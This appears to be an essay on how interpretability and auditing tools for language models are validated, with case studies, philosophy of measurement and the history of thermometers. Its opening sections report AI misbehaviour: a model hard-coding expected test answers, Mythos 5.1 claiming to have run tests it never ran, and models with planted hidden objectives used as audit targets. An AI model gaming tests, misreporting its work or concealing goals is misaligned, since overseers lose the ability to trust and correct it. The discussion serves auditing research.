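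*AuditBench* also describes a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the agent doesn't benefit. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder picked out a direction for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score on AuditBench can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent ignored what the tool found. *Pando* partly separates these two explanations by checking the tools' scores directly. Relevance patching and gradients distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every field. The sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5, which is chance level, so they gave an agent little useful evidence on those models.

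Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench neither limits the number of questions nor controls what the models reveal when asked. AuditBench compares each tool with chat alone, which guards against the crudest form of the elicitation confounder, but it doesn't test the tools under equal conditions. The autoencoder's output came from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the agent could steer the best prompting tools with hints. The results show which tools were most useful as the researchers had set them up, but are weaker evidence of how much information each could provide.

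The scoring also ignores false alarms, so an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full marks. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, but an auditor also needs to know what a tool reports about a model without one, which is what a null model is for.

A small amount of extra training may leave unusually clear traces in a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares fine-tuned models with the originals and reports that the changes in behaviour are concentrated along one main direction in the difference between their weights. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find.

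### What one system card offers as validation

AI companies already use such tools on models with no planted answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relies on a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for thoughts that the model did not express.

An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description instead of a list of coefficients. One language model turns an activation h into a text z, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², which doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries of ordinary text so that the descriptions begin as normal prose.

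For the system card, an investigator based on Claude used the NLA on conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one conversation, the model could not run code, but it reported that one of its two strategies for a computer game had won decisively in its tests. According to the NLA's text, the model "never actually ran it in the session". Anyone can confirm from the conversation that no test took place, but the further claim that the model knew this as it wrote depends on the NLA.

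The section on these findings gives no accuracy figure for the NLA and no comparison with ordinary conversations. The validation it cites, from a paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, was done on other models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), with a separate NLA trained for each.

That paper is candid about the central difficulty, which is that nobody can observe what a model believes. It checks the tool in less direct ways:

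- **Claims about the text.** An NLA sometimes describes what the model has been reading, and researchers can compare this with the actual text. It made false claims at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated over several words were more reliable than isolated ones.
- **Changes that should alter a belief.** The researchers made test prompts more realistic, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. Signs of suspicion in the NLA's text fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets of prompts, though some differences were within the noise. They also rose and fell as expected when the researchers added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested.
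- **Predictions about something else.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The Russian case is good evidence because the training data could have proved the suspicion wrong. The tests with altered prompts are weaker but still useful, because they show that the NLA's text responds to the right things. The paper states that the resulting percentages do not measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

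Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model with the hidden objective. Agents with an NLA found the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Two features of this test limit how far its result applies to other audits. First, the researchers chose the layer because earlier work on the same model had located the relevant information there, and an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Second, the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions began as a copy of a model that had read about the invented study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training drew out this knowledge. If so, the NLA may partly be a very effective way of asking the model what it knows, which is another form of the elicitation confounder. An auditor might not mind, but the descriptions would then be weaker evidence about the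 particular activation they are supposed to describe.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern that the evaluators in that earlier card, which come largely from the same family of models, may agree because they share assumptions. In the September card, Claude also investigated the conversations and grouped the findings, and the NLA started from a copy of the model it describes. Human reviewers can catch a badly supported interpretation, but they had no independent record of the model's beliefs to compare it with.

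Anthropic concludes that none of the findings indicates a significant problem with the model's alignment. Because this conclusion is reassuring, the NLA's omissions matter as much as its errors. In one of the paper's tests, a model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The NLA's text showed suspicion of a test in fewer of these conversations than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but the NLA's text did not mention the suspicion even right beside the places where the model wrote it down.

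## What the three kinds of validation assume and what they can show

Each of the seven validation attempts took something as known to test a tool and left at least one assumption unchecked.

| Case | Taken as known | Tested | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps under general tests | A good map depends on the weights, and deleting its top pixels does damage | Gradient-based tools | That these properties go with faithfulness |
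| Planted clues and hand-set weights | Which part of an image reveals the label, or every weight | Attribution tools | That the tools do as well on ordinary networks |
| Probes for grammar and deception | Linguists' tags, or an instruction to lie | Probes and lie detectors | That the model uses what a probe can read, and that instructed lies resemble other lies |
| Published circuits | A list of heads and their roles | Circuit-finding tools and AI agents | That the list is complete and correct |
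| Transformers built around a program | The program and the components that run it | Circuit-finding tools | That the tools do as well on ordinary networks |
| Synthetic features and random dictionaries | The features behind artificial activations, or which parts were random | Sparse autoencoders and their usual scores | That a language model's activations consist of such features |
| Hidden rules and behaviours | The rule that researchers trained in | Tools used by an AI agent | That ordinary training leaves similar traces |

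The tests of saliency maps were methodist, while validation against published circuits was particularist. The other cases relied mostly on construction, which provided answers without using an interpretability tool. But those answers are about models built for the test, so extending the results to the models people use requires a further argument.

### From constructed models to ordinary ones

Someone who trusts a tool on an ordinary model because it did well on constructed ones is reasoning roughly as follows:

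1. The tool explains the constructed models correctly.
2. Whether it explains a network correctly depends only on certain properties of the network, such as the size of its gradients or how far its features overlap.
3. The ordinary model resembles the constructed ones in those properties.
4. Therefore, the tool explains the ordinary model correctly.

Researchers can check the first premise if the constructed network really uses the planted answer. The next two premises together make up the transfer premise. To find out which properties matter, researchers can vary one at a time in the constructed models and see when the tool starts to fail, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with synthetic features. This can't show that the list of properties is complete, because researchers can only vary properties they have thought of.

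The circularity returns when we claim that the ordinary model resembles the constructed ones. We can measure some of the relevant properties, such as the size of the gradients or the number of dimensions. But we can't simply measure how many features a language model has, whether it stores them as directions, or how many of its components could perform each other's functions. We build interpretability tools to find these things out, so to know that a tool transfers, we would already need some of the knowledge it is supposed to provide.

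Adding more constructed models does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a tool correctly explains all 60 models in a random sample from a large collection of constructed models. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the tool fails on at most about 5 per cent of the collection. This result does not cover GPT-2, because GPT-2 is not in the collection.

A varied collection does help in another way. If a tool works equally well on test models with a thousand features and with a million, a researcher needs to know only that the ordinary model's number of features lies somewhere in that range. The researcher is still making a claim about the ordinary model's internals, but one that is easier to defend. This is the best argument for using test models that differ widely.

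People disagree about who has to defend such claims. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report problems with explanations of very small networks. They acknowledge that large language models might not have these problems, but say that anyone who thinks the problems disappear with size must show why. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who expects a tool's successes on small networks to carry over to large ones.

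### When failure on an easy case is conclusive

Several builders of test models claim, more cautiously, that a tool that fails on an easy model will also fail on a hard one, even though success on the easy one proves little. Lindner and colleagues meant this when they called compiled transformers a minimum bar. The claim depends on what counts as easy, because a network that a person can work out by hand may still be hard for a particular tool.

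Suppose a tool switches off each attention head in turn, measures the effect, and reports every head whose effect is more than three standard deviations above the average. In a toy model with 8 heads, two have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two heads are only 1.7 standard deviations above the average and the tool reports nothing. If the same two heads were among the 144 in GPT-2 Small, and the others had no effect, the average would fall to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.12. The two heads would then be 8.4 standard deviations above the average, and the tool would report both.

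Real test models have probably been unfair in similar ways. Some lack a signal that certain tools need, such as the InterpBench transformers, whose gradients were unusually small. *Pando* used sparse autoencoders trained on the original Gemma instead of the modified models. Poor training settings probably explain why the Matryoshka design came first in one study of SynthSAEBench data and last in another. The answer key can also be wrong, for example when a network uses only part of a planted clue.

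A tool's failure on a constructed network refutes the claim that the tool works on every network of that kind. To conclude that it would also fail on an ordinary model, researchers need to know why it failed and whether the same cause is present in that model, which they can often check. Extending a success takes much more knowledge of the ordinary model, because researchers would have to rule out every obstacle that the constructed network lacked, including obstacles nobody has imagined. Failures are therefore better evidence than successes, but only once researchers have diagnosed them.

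Null models avoid much of this difficulty, because a researcher can make one by scrambling the model under study. If a tool finds equally convincing structure before and after the scrambling, its output is not evidence of anything the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several ways to scramble a model that take little compute, such as resetting one block of layers or rotating the activations at one layer. Each tests something different. Twenty scrambled copies are enough in principle to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. However, beating a null model shows only that the tool has found something beyond what the null model contains, and the tool may still have described it wrongly.

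### Whether agreement between tests is enough

If no single test is trustworthy, perhaps several together are. Suppose half of all tools are good, and each of three tests passes 80 per cent of good tools and 20 per cent of bad ones. A tool that passes one test is then good with a probability of 80 per cent. If the tests make their mistakes independently, a tool that passes all three is good with a probability of

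0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98 per cent

Now suppose the tests share a weakness, as ROAR and ROAD share a bias towards blurred maps, and one in ten bad tools passes every test because of it. Each of the other bad tools has an independent one-in-nine chance of passing any given test, so each test still passes 20 per cent of bad tools overall. But about 10 per cent of bad tools now pass all three tests, and the probability that a tool that passes all three is good drops to 83 per cent, only three percentage points higher than after a single test.

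The calculation requires the tests to be independent when a tool is bad, meaning that one test passing it doesn't make another more likely to pass it. Agreement between the tests can't establish this, because tests also agree when they make the same mistake. Measuring shared mistakes directly would require tools known to be bad, but identifying bad tools is the original problem. Researchers can make some bad tools deliberately, as Song and colleagues did by blurring finished maps. Otherwise, they have to argue from how the tests work that shared mistakes are unlikely.

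Physicists have made arguments of this kind successfully. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance called a mole. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that value. The two results agreed closely. A mistake about Brownian motion was unlikely to have pushed both towards the same wrong number, because the motion was Perrin's evidence but a source of noise in Millikan's experiment.

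But Isaac also points out that all these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement does not support that assumption in the way it supports the value of the constant. Interpretability methods also share assumptions. Most tests of sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and ACDC and the published circuit it partly recovered both depend on patching. Agreement between methods that share an assumption would not reveal that the assumption was false.

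Agreement in interpretability is also more likely to arise by chance. Two measurements are unlikely to match to several digits by coincidence, but two tests that rank three tools at random will produce the same order one time in six. Often the tests don't agree. In MIB, for example, the tool rankings from the planted circuit and from the faithfulness scores on GPT-2 were almost unrelated.

### Letting cases and criteria correct each other

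Chisholm recognised only three responses to the problem of the criterion, but many later philosophers have added others. The best known uses reflective equilibrium. We begin with beliefs about particular cases and about criteria, and treat neither as final. When they conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until they all fit together.

Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, describes Thomas Kelly's view that this method occupies a spectrum between particularism and methodism. Where someone falls on the spectrum depends on how often they let cases overrule criteria. Pickavance himself thinks there is no real distinction between particularism and methodism, partly because people can turn claims into methods and back. Moore's claim to know that he has hands becomes the rule "reject any argument that I don't know I have hands". In the same way,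 "head 9.9 copies names" becomes "reject any tool whose results contradict the claim that head 9.9 copies names". The conversion works, but the two kinds of validation still differ in practice. The rule about head 9.9 commits a researcher to a claim about one part of one network, while a deletion test commits them to a claim about every image classifier.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two main objections to reflective equilibrium. Sceptics object that starting from any beliefs assumes an answer to part of the question. The method may also be circular, since someone could use it to conclude that it is a good method, and philosophers disagree about whether that circularity is harmless. A more practical worry for interpretability is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. Researchers could revise SynthSAEBench and SAEBench in light of each other until the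 two agreed completely, and both would still be misleading if language models did not store features as directions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) propose a procedure of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis that later results may overturn. Researchers then ask whether the model uses the information in that unit, what function the unit serves and how the units' functions fit together. Finally, they check what stays the same in other models or training runs, and return to the original choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training while the components that carry it out change. A researcher who had claimed that certain heads were the mechanism should then revise the claim to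 be about the algorithm.

One of their examples, from neuroscience, shows how a case can lead researchers to correct a criterion. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered. If a part is important only when silencing it has a lasting effect, neither side would count as important. But when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side had been able to restore the other, so the rule needed an exception for backups. Researchers needed the same exception for GPT-2's name-mover heads.

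Hu and colleagues tell researchers which question to ask next, but not how much weight to give a case that conflicts with a criterion. They have not run the whole procedure on a model.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, published in August 2026, did run such a procedure. It describes experiments on a network by the equation

ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components the researcher changed and by how much, ỹ holds the measured changes in output, x holds the effects to be estimated, and w is what the estimated effects don't predict. The researcher starts by assuming that effects add up, then tests the estimates on interventions not used in the fitting. If the errors are too large and follow a pattern, the researcher adds terms for pairs of components or changes the list of components.

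Erramilli applied this to a series of systems, giving up some outside knowledge at each step:

1. a small transformer trained on artificial sequences for which anyone can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe
2. an artificial system with four planted effects among 2,080 possible ones
3. compiled Tracr programs, described with different sets of variables
4. GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, which has published groups of heads but no exact answer
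5. Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model for which only its responses were available

The assumption that effects add up had to be revised more than once. One Tracr program detects the letter A followed by B. Adding effects predicted the program's values perfectly when there was a variable for the completed detector. When there were only variables for the current and previous letters, it explained about half the variation, and explaining the rest required a product of the two. In GPT-2, removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.46, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.35. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. On Qwen, addition alone explained 98 per cent of the variation in new responses, and including 28 pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

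This approach breaks the transfer premise into smaller steps, so a faulty procedure has several chances to fail before it reaches a model with no known answer. Each step still relies on the next system being similar enough to the previous one. No result on Qwen could have shown that the procedure got the mechanism wrong, and Erramilli claims only that it predicted the model's responses.

### How thermometers were validated

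The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang studied a science that began with no standard of its own. Early makers of thermometers wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as temperature rises. To find out, they needed to measure the temperature in some other way, and every other way of putting a number on it raised the same question. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept a private standard. Lecture notes on Chang's book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, show what happened when people filled thermometers with different liquids:

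| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because those points define the scale. The table doesn't show which one is right in between, just as two conflicting saliency maps don't show which one is faithful. The boiling point could serve as a standard only if water always boils at the same temperature, and someone had to establish that. Likewise, the particularist's accepted circuits can serve as standards only if they are correct.

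Progress began with the sense of touch, which the instruments first matched and later corrected. For example, a cave feels colder in summer than in winter, but the liquid in a tube stands higher there in summer. Isaac quotes Chang's term for this process, "epistemic iteration", in which each stage of knowledge builds on and improves the one before, without ever resting on a secure foundation.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers in a way that assumed very little about heat. He required thermometers of the same type to give the same reading in the same situation. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this as a minimal condition for treating temperature as a quantity at all. Air thermometers met it better than rival types. Regnault did not prove that air expands evenly. He could always have varied some further detail of the instruments, so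 at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

Furnaces were too hot for most of these instruments. Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, each as poorly established as his. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, writes of these methods that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". This agreement was real evidence because the methods rested on different unproven assumptions. One depended on how fast hot objects cool and another on how air expands, so there was little reason to expect them to be wrong by the same amount.

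Like Regnault, interpretability researchers have rival instruments and no independent standard, and a crude test can help them build a better one that later replaces it. They also have advantages over him, because they can copy a model exactly and set its internal state to any value they like.

But thermometry had advantages that interpretability lacks. Everyone could feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, whereas nobody has a comparable sense of what a network is computing. Water also stayed the same while the instruments improved, but companies replace their language models every few months, and a fact about one model may not hold for the next. Most importantly, Regnault could treat a disagreement between two thermometers as a fault because a body can't have two temperatures at once. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model may share only about 30 per cent of their features,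 and whether this is a fault depends on whether the model has only one correct explanation.

### Several explanations of one network

Small networks already show how two explanations can fit equally well. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, call their sum s, and let a network compute

u = s, v = max(0, 3s − 2) and output = 2u − v

Any output above 0.5 counts as a "yes". Like the one-line network at the start, this network outputs "yes" when exactly one input is on.

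| Inputs on | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 0 |

One explanation is that u detects "at least one input is on", v detects "both are on", and the network outputs "yes" when u's condition holds and v's doesn't. A rival explanation swaps the roles, so that v detects "at least one" by being 1 or more and u detects "both" by reaching 2. Both explanations fit every row of the table.

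We can decide between the two explanations by leaving both inputs off, so that u is 0, and setting v to 1, its value in a run with one input on. The rival explanation predicts a "yes", because v indicates that at least one input is on and u does not indicate that both are. The original explanation predicts a "no", because u does not indicate that at least one input is on. The output is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, a "no", so the rival explanation is wrong.

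Méloux and colleagues found that experiments like this often support more than one explanation. They trained a network to do the same task with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They first found 85 parts of the network that could do the task alone. Each part could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 interpretations in all. They then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed every swapping experiment, in a total of 159 placements.

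Some of these explanations may differ only in whether they include an unimportant unit, so the counts probably exaggerate how many distinct explanations there are. But the two algorithms disagree about what the network calculates along the way. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they must do many tasks with the same components.

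The problem also arises outside exhaustive searches of tiny networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies of the same algorithmic task that arrived at incompatible mechanisms, both of which had seemed valid.

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of the problem that need different remedies. When the evidence is too limited to distinguish between the explanations, researchers can restrict what counts as an acceptable explanation, for example by limiting the size of a probe. When the network contains several mechanisms that could each perform the task, they need more informative interventions, like the swap above. If several explanations still remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

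This also affects validation by construction. Researchers who plant a program know one correct explanation, but a tool may return another that passes the same experiments. Marking that explanation wrong would be a mistake, so a fair benchmark would have to accept every explanation that passes.

### Usefulness and truth

One pragmatic response, which Méloux and colleagues describe sympathetically, is to stop asking which explanation is true and accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position by comparing networks with living things. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true way to divide up an animal. Likewise, when a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, it may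 be wrong to ask which dictionary is correct, and the better one is whichever helps more with the task.

This view makes tools much easier to validate, because anyone can check a prediction about an experiment by running it. But *The Dead Salmons*, which is broadly pragmatic, warns that a test of usefulness needs a null model as much as any other test does, because a random dictionary might be equally useful.

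Control can also succeed for the wrong reason. Erramilli took an estimate of a transformer's belief about one hidden process, deliberately mixed in its belief about an unrelated process, and used the result to adjust the target belief. The error in the target belief fell from 25.02 to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 that a pure estimate achieved, but the disturbance to the unrelated belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who measured only the target would have missed this disturbance. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should also measure side effects, but they would need to know which ones to look for.

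The realist replies that truth matters because an explanation that describes the real mechanism should keep working in untested situations, while one that merely fits the tests may not. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words might detect doctors or might detect men. Both explanations predict the model's behaviour perfectly on such text, but their predictions differ when the text mentions a woman doctor, and only the doctor explanation implies that the model is biased.

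The realist still needs a way to choose between explanations that have passed the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend qualities that philosophers of science have long valued, such as simplicity and the power to unify separate observations, and take these to be reliable signs of truth. But different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. The claim that simple explanations of networks tend to be true is also a methodist criterion. To check it, researchers would need explanations they already knew to be true.

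A more modest realism may be enough. Chang thinks thermometry can't progress by getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a reading with temperature itself. Isaac disagrees, arguing that when methods with different assumptions converge on a precise value, something stable in the world must be responsible, even if our theory of it later proves wrong. For networks, this suggests believing whatever the surviving explanations have in common. Even before the deciding experiment on the small network above, both explanations implied that one unit distinguishes "none" from "at least one" and that the other distinguishes "both" from the rest. For a large model, the explanations might have very little in common.

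### The sceptic's case

The sceptic about interpretability tools who is hardest to answer accepts memory, arithmetic and ordinary experiments, and doubts only that anyone has good reason to believe a tool's results about the inside of an ordinary model when no other method can confirm them. Chisholm could answer a general sceptic by saying that we do know many things, but nobody can yet give a similar answer about the insides of large networks, because the secure claims about them are few and narrow.

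The sceptic poses a dilemma. If researchers can confirm a tool's claim in some other way, they did not need the tool to establish it. If they can't, they have to rely entirely on the tool's record, which consists of claims that people could confirm. A good record on those claims may not show that the tool is right about the others. For example, researchers could confirm from the conversation that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had not run the tests it reported, but not that the model knew this. An NLA that was always right about the contents of conversations might still be wrong about what models know, and we would have no way of finding out.

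People who use the tools can fairly object to the first half of the dilemma, because confirming a claim is often much easier than thinking of it. The NLA led researchers to suspect that faulty training data was behind a model's unexpected answers in Russian, and they then found the data. A tool can be useful for suggesting hypotheses even if its reports are never accepted as evidence. The sceptic can accept this and still object when a company relies on a tool to show that a model has no hidden objective.

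Other defenders appeal to reliability. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws on the philosophical view that a reliable process can justify a belief even when nobody can fully explain how the process works. Most people who trust their eyesight could not explain how it works, but they have had many opportunities to discover when it misleads them. On this view, we may trust a tool if it is reliable, but the sceptic is asking whether it is reliable.

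The history of the thermometer is a better answer to the sceptic, who assumes that if we need cases to find a method and a method to find cases, we can never have either. People once had neither a temperature scale nor a thermometer they had reason to trust, and they eventually developed both. The sceptic can reply that temperature takes a single value and follows the same laws everywhere, and that nobody has shown anything similar for the features and circuits of a language model.
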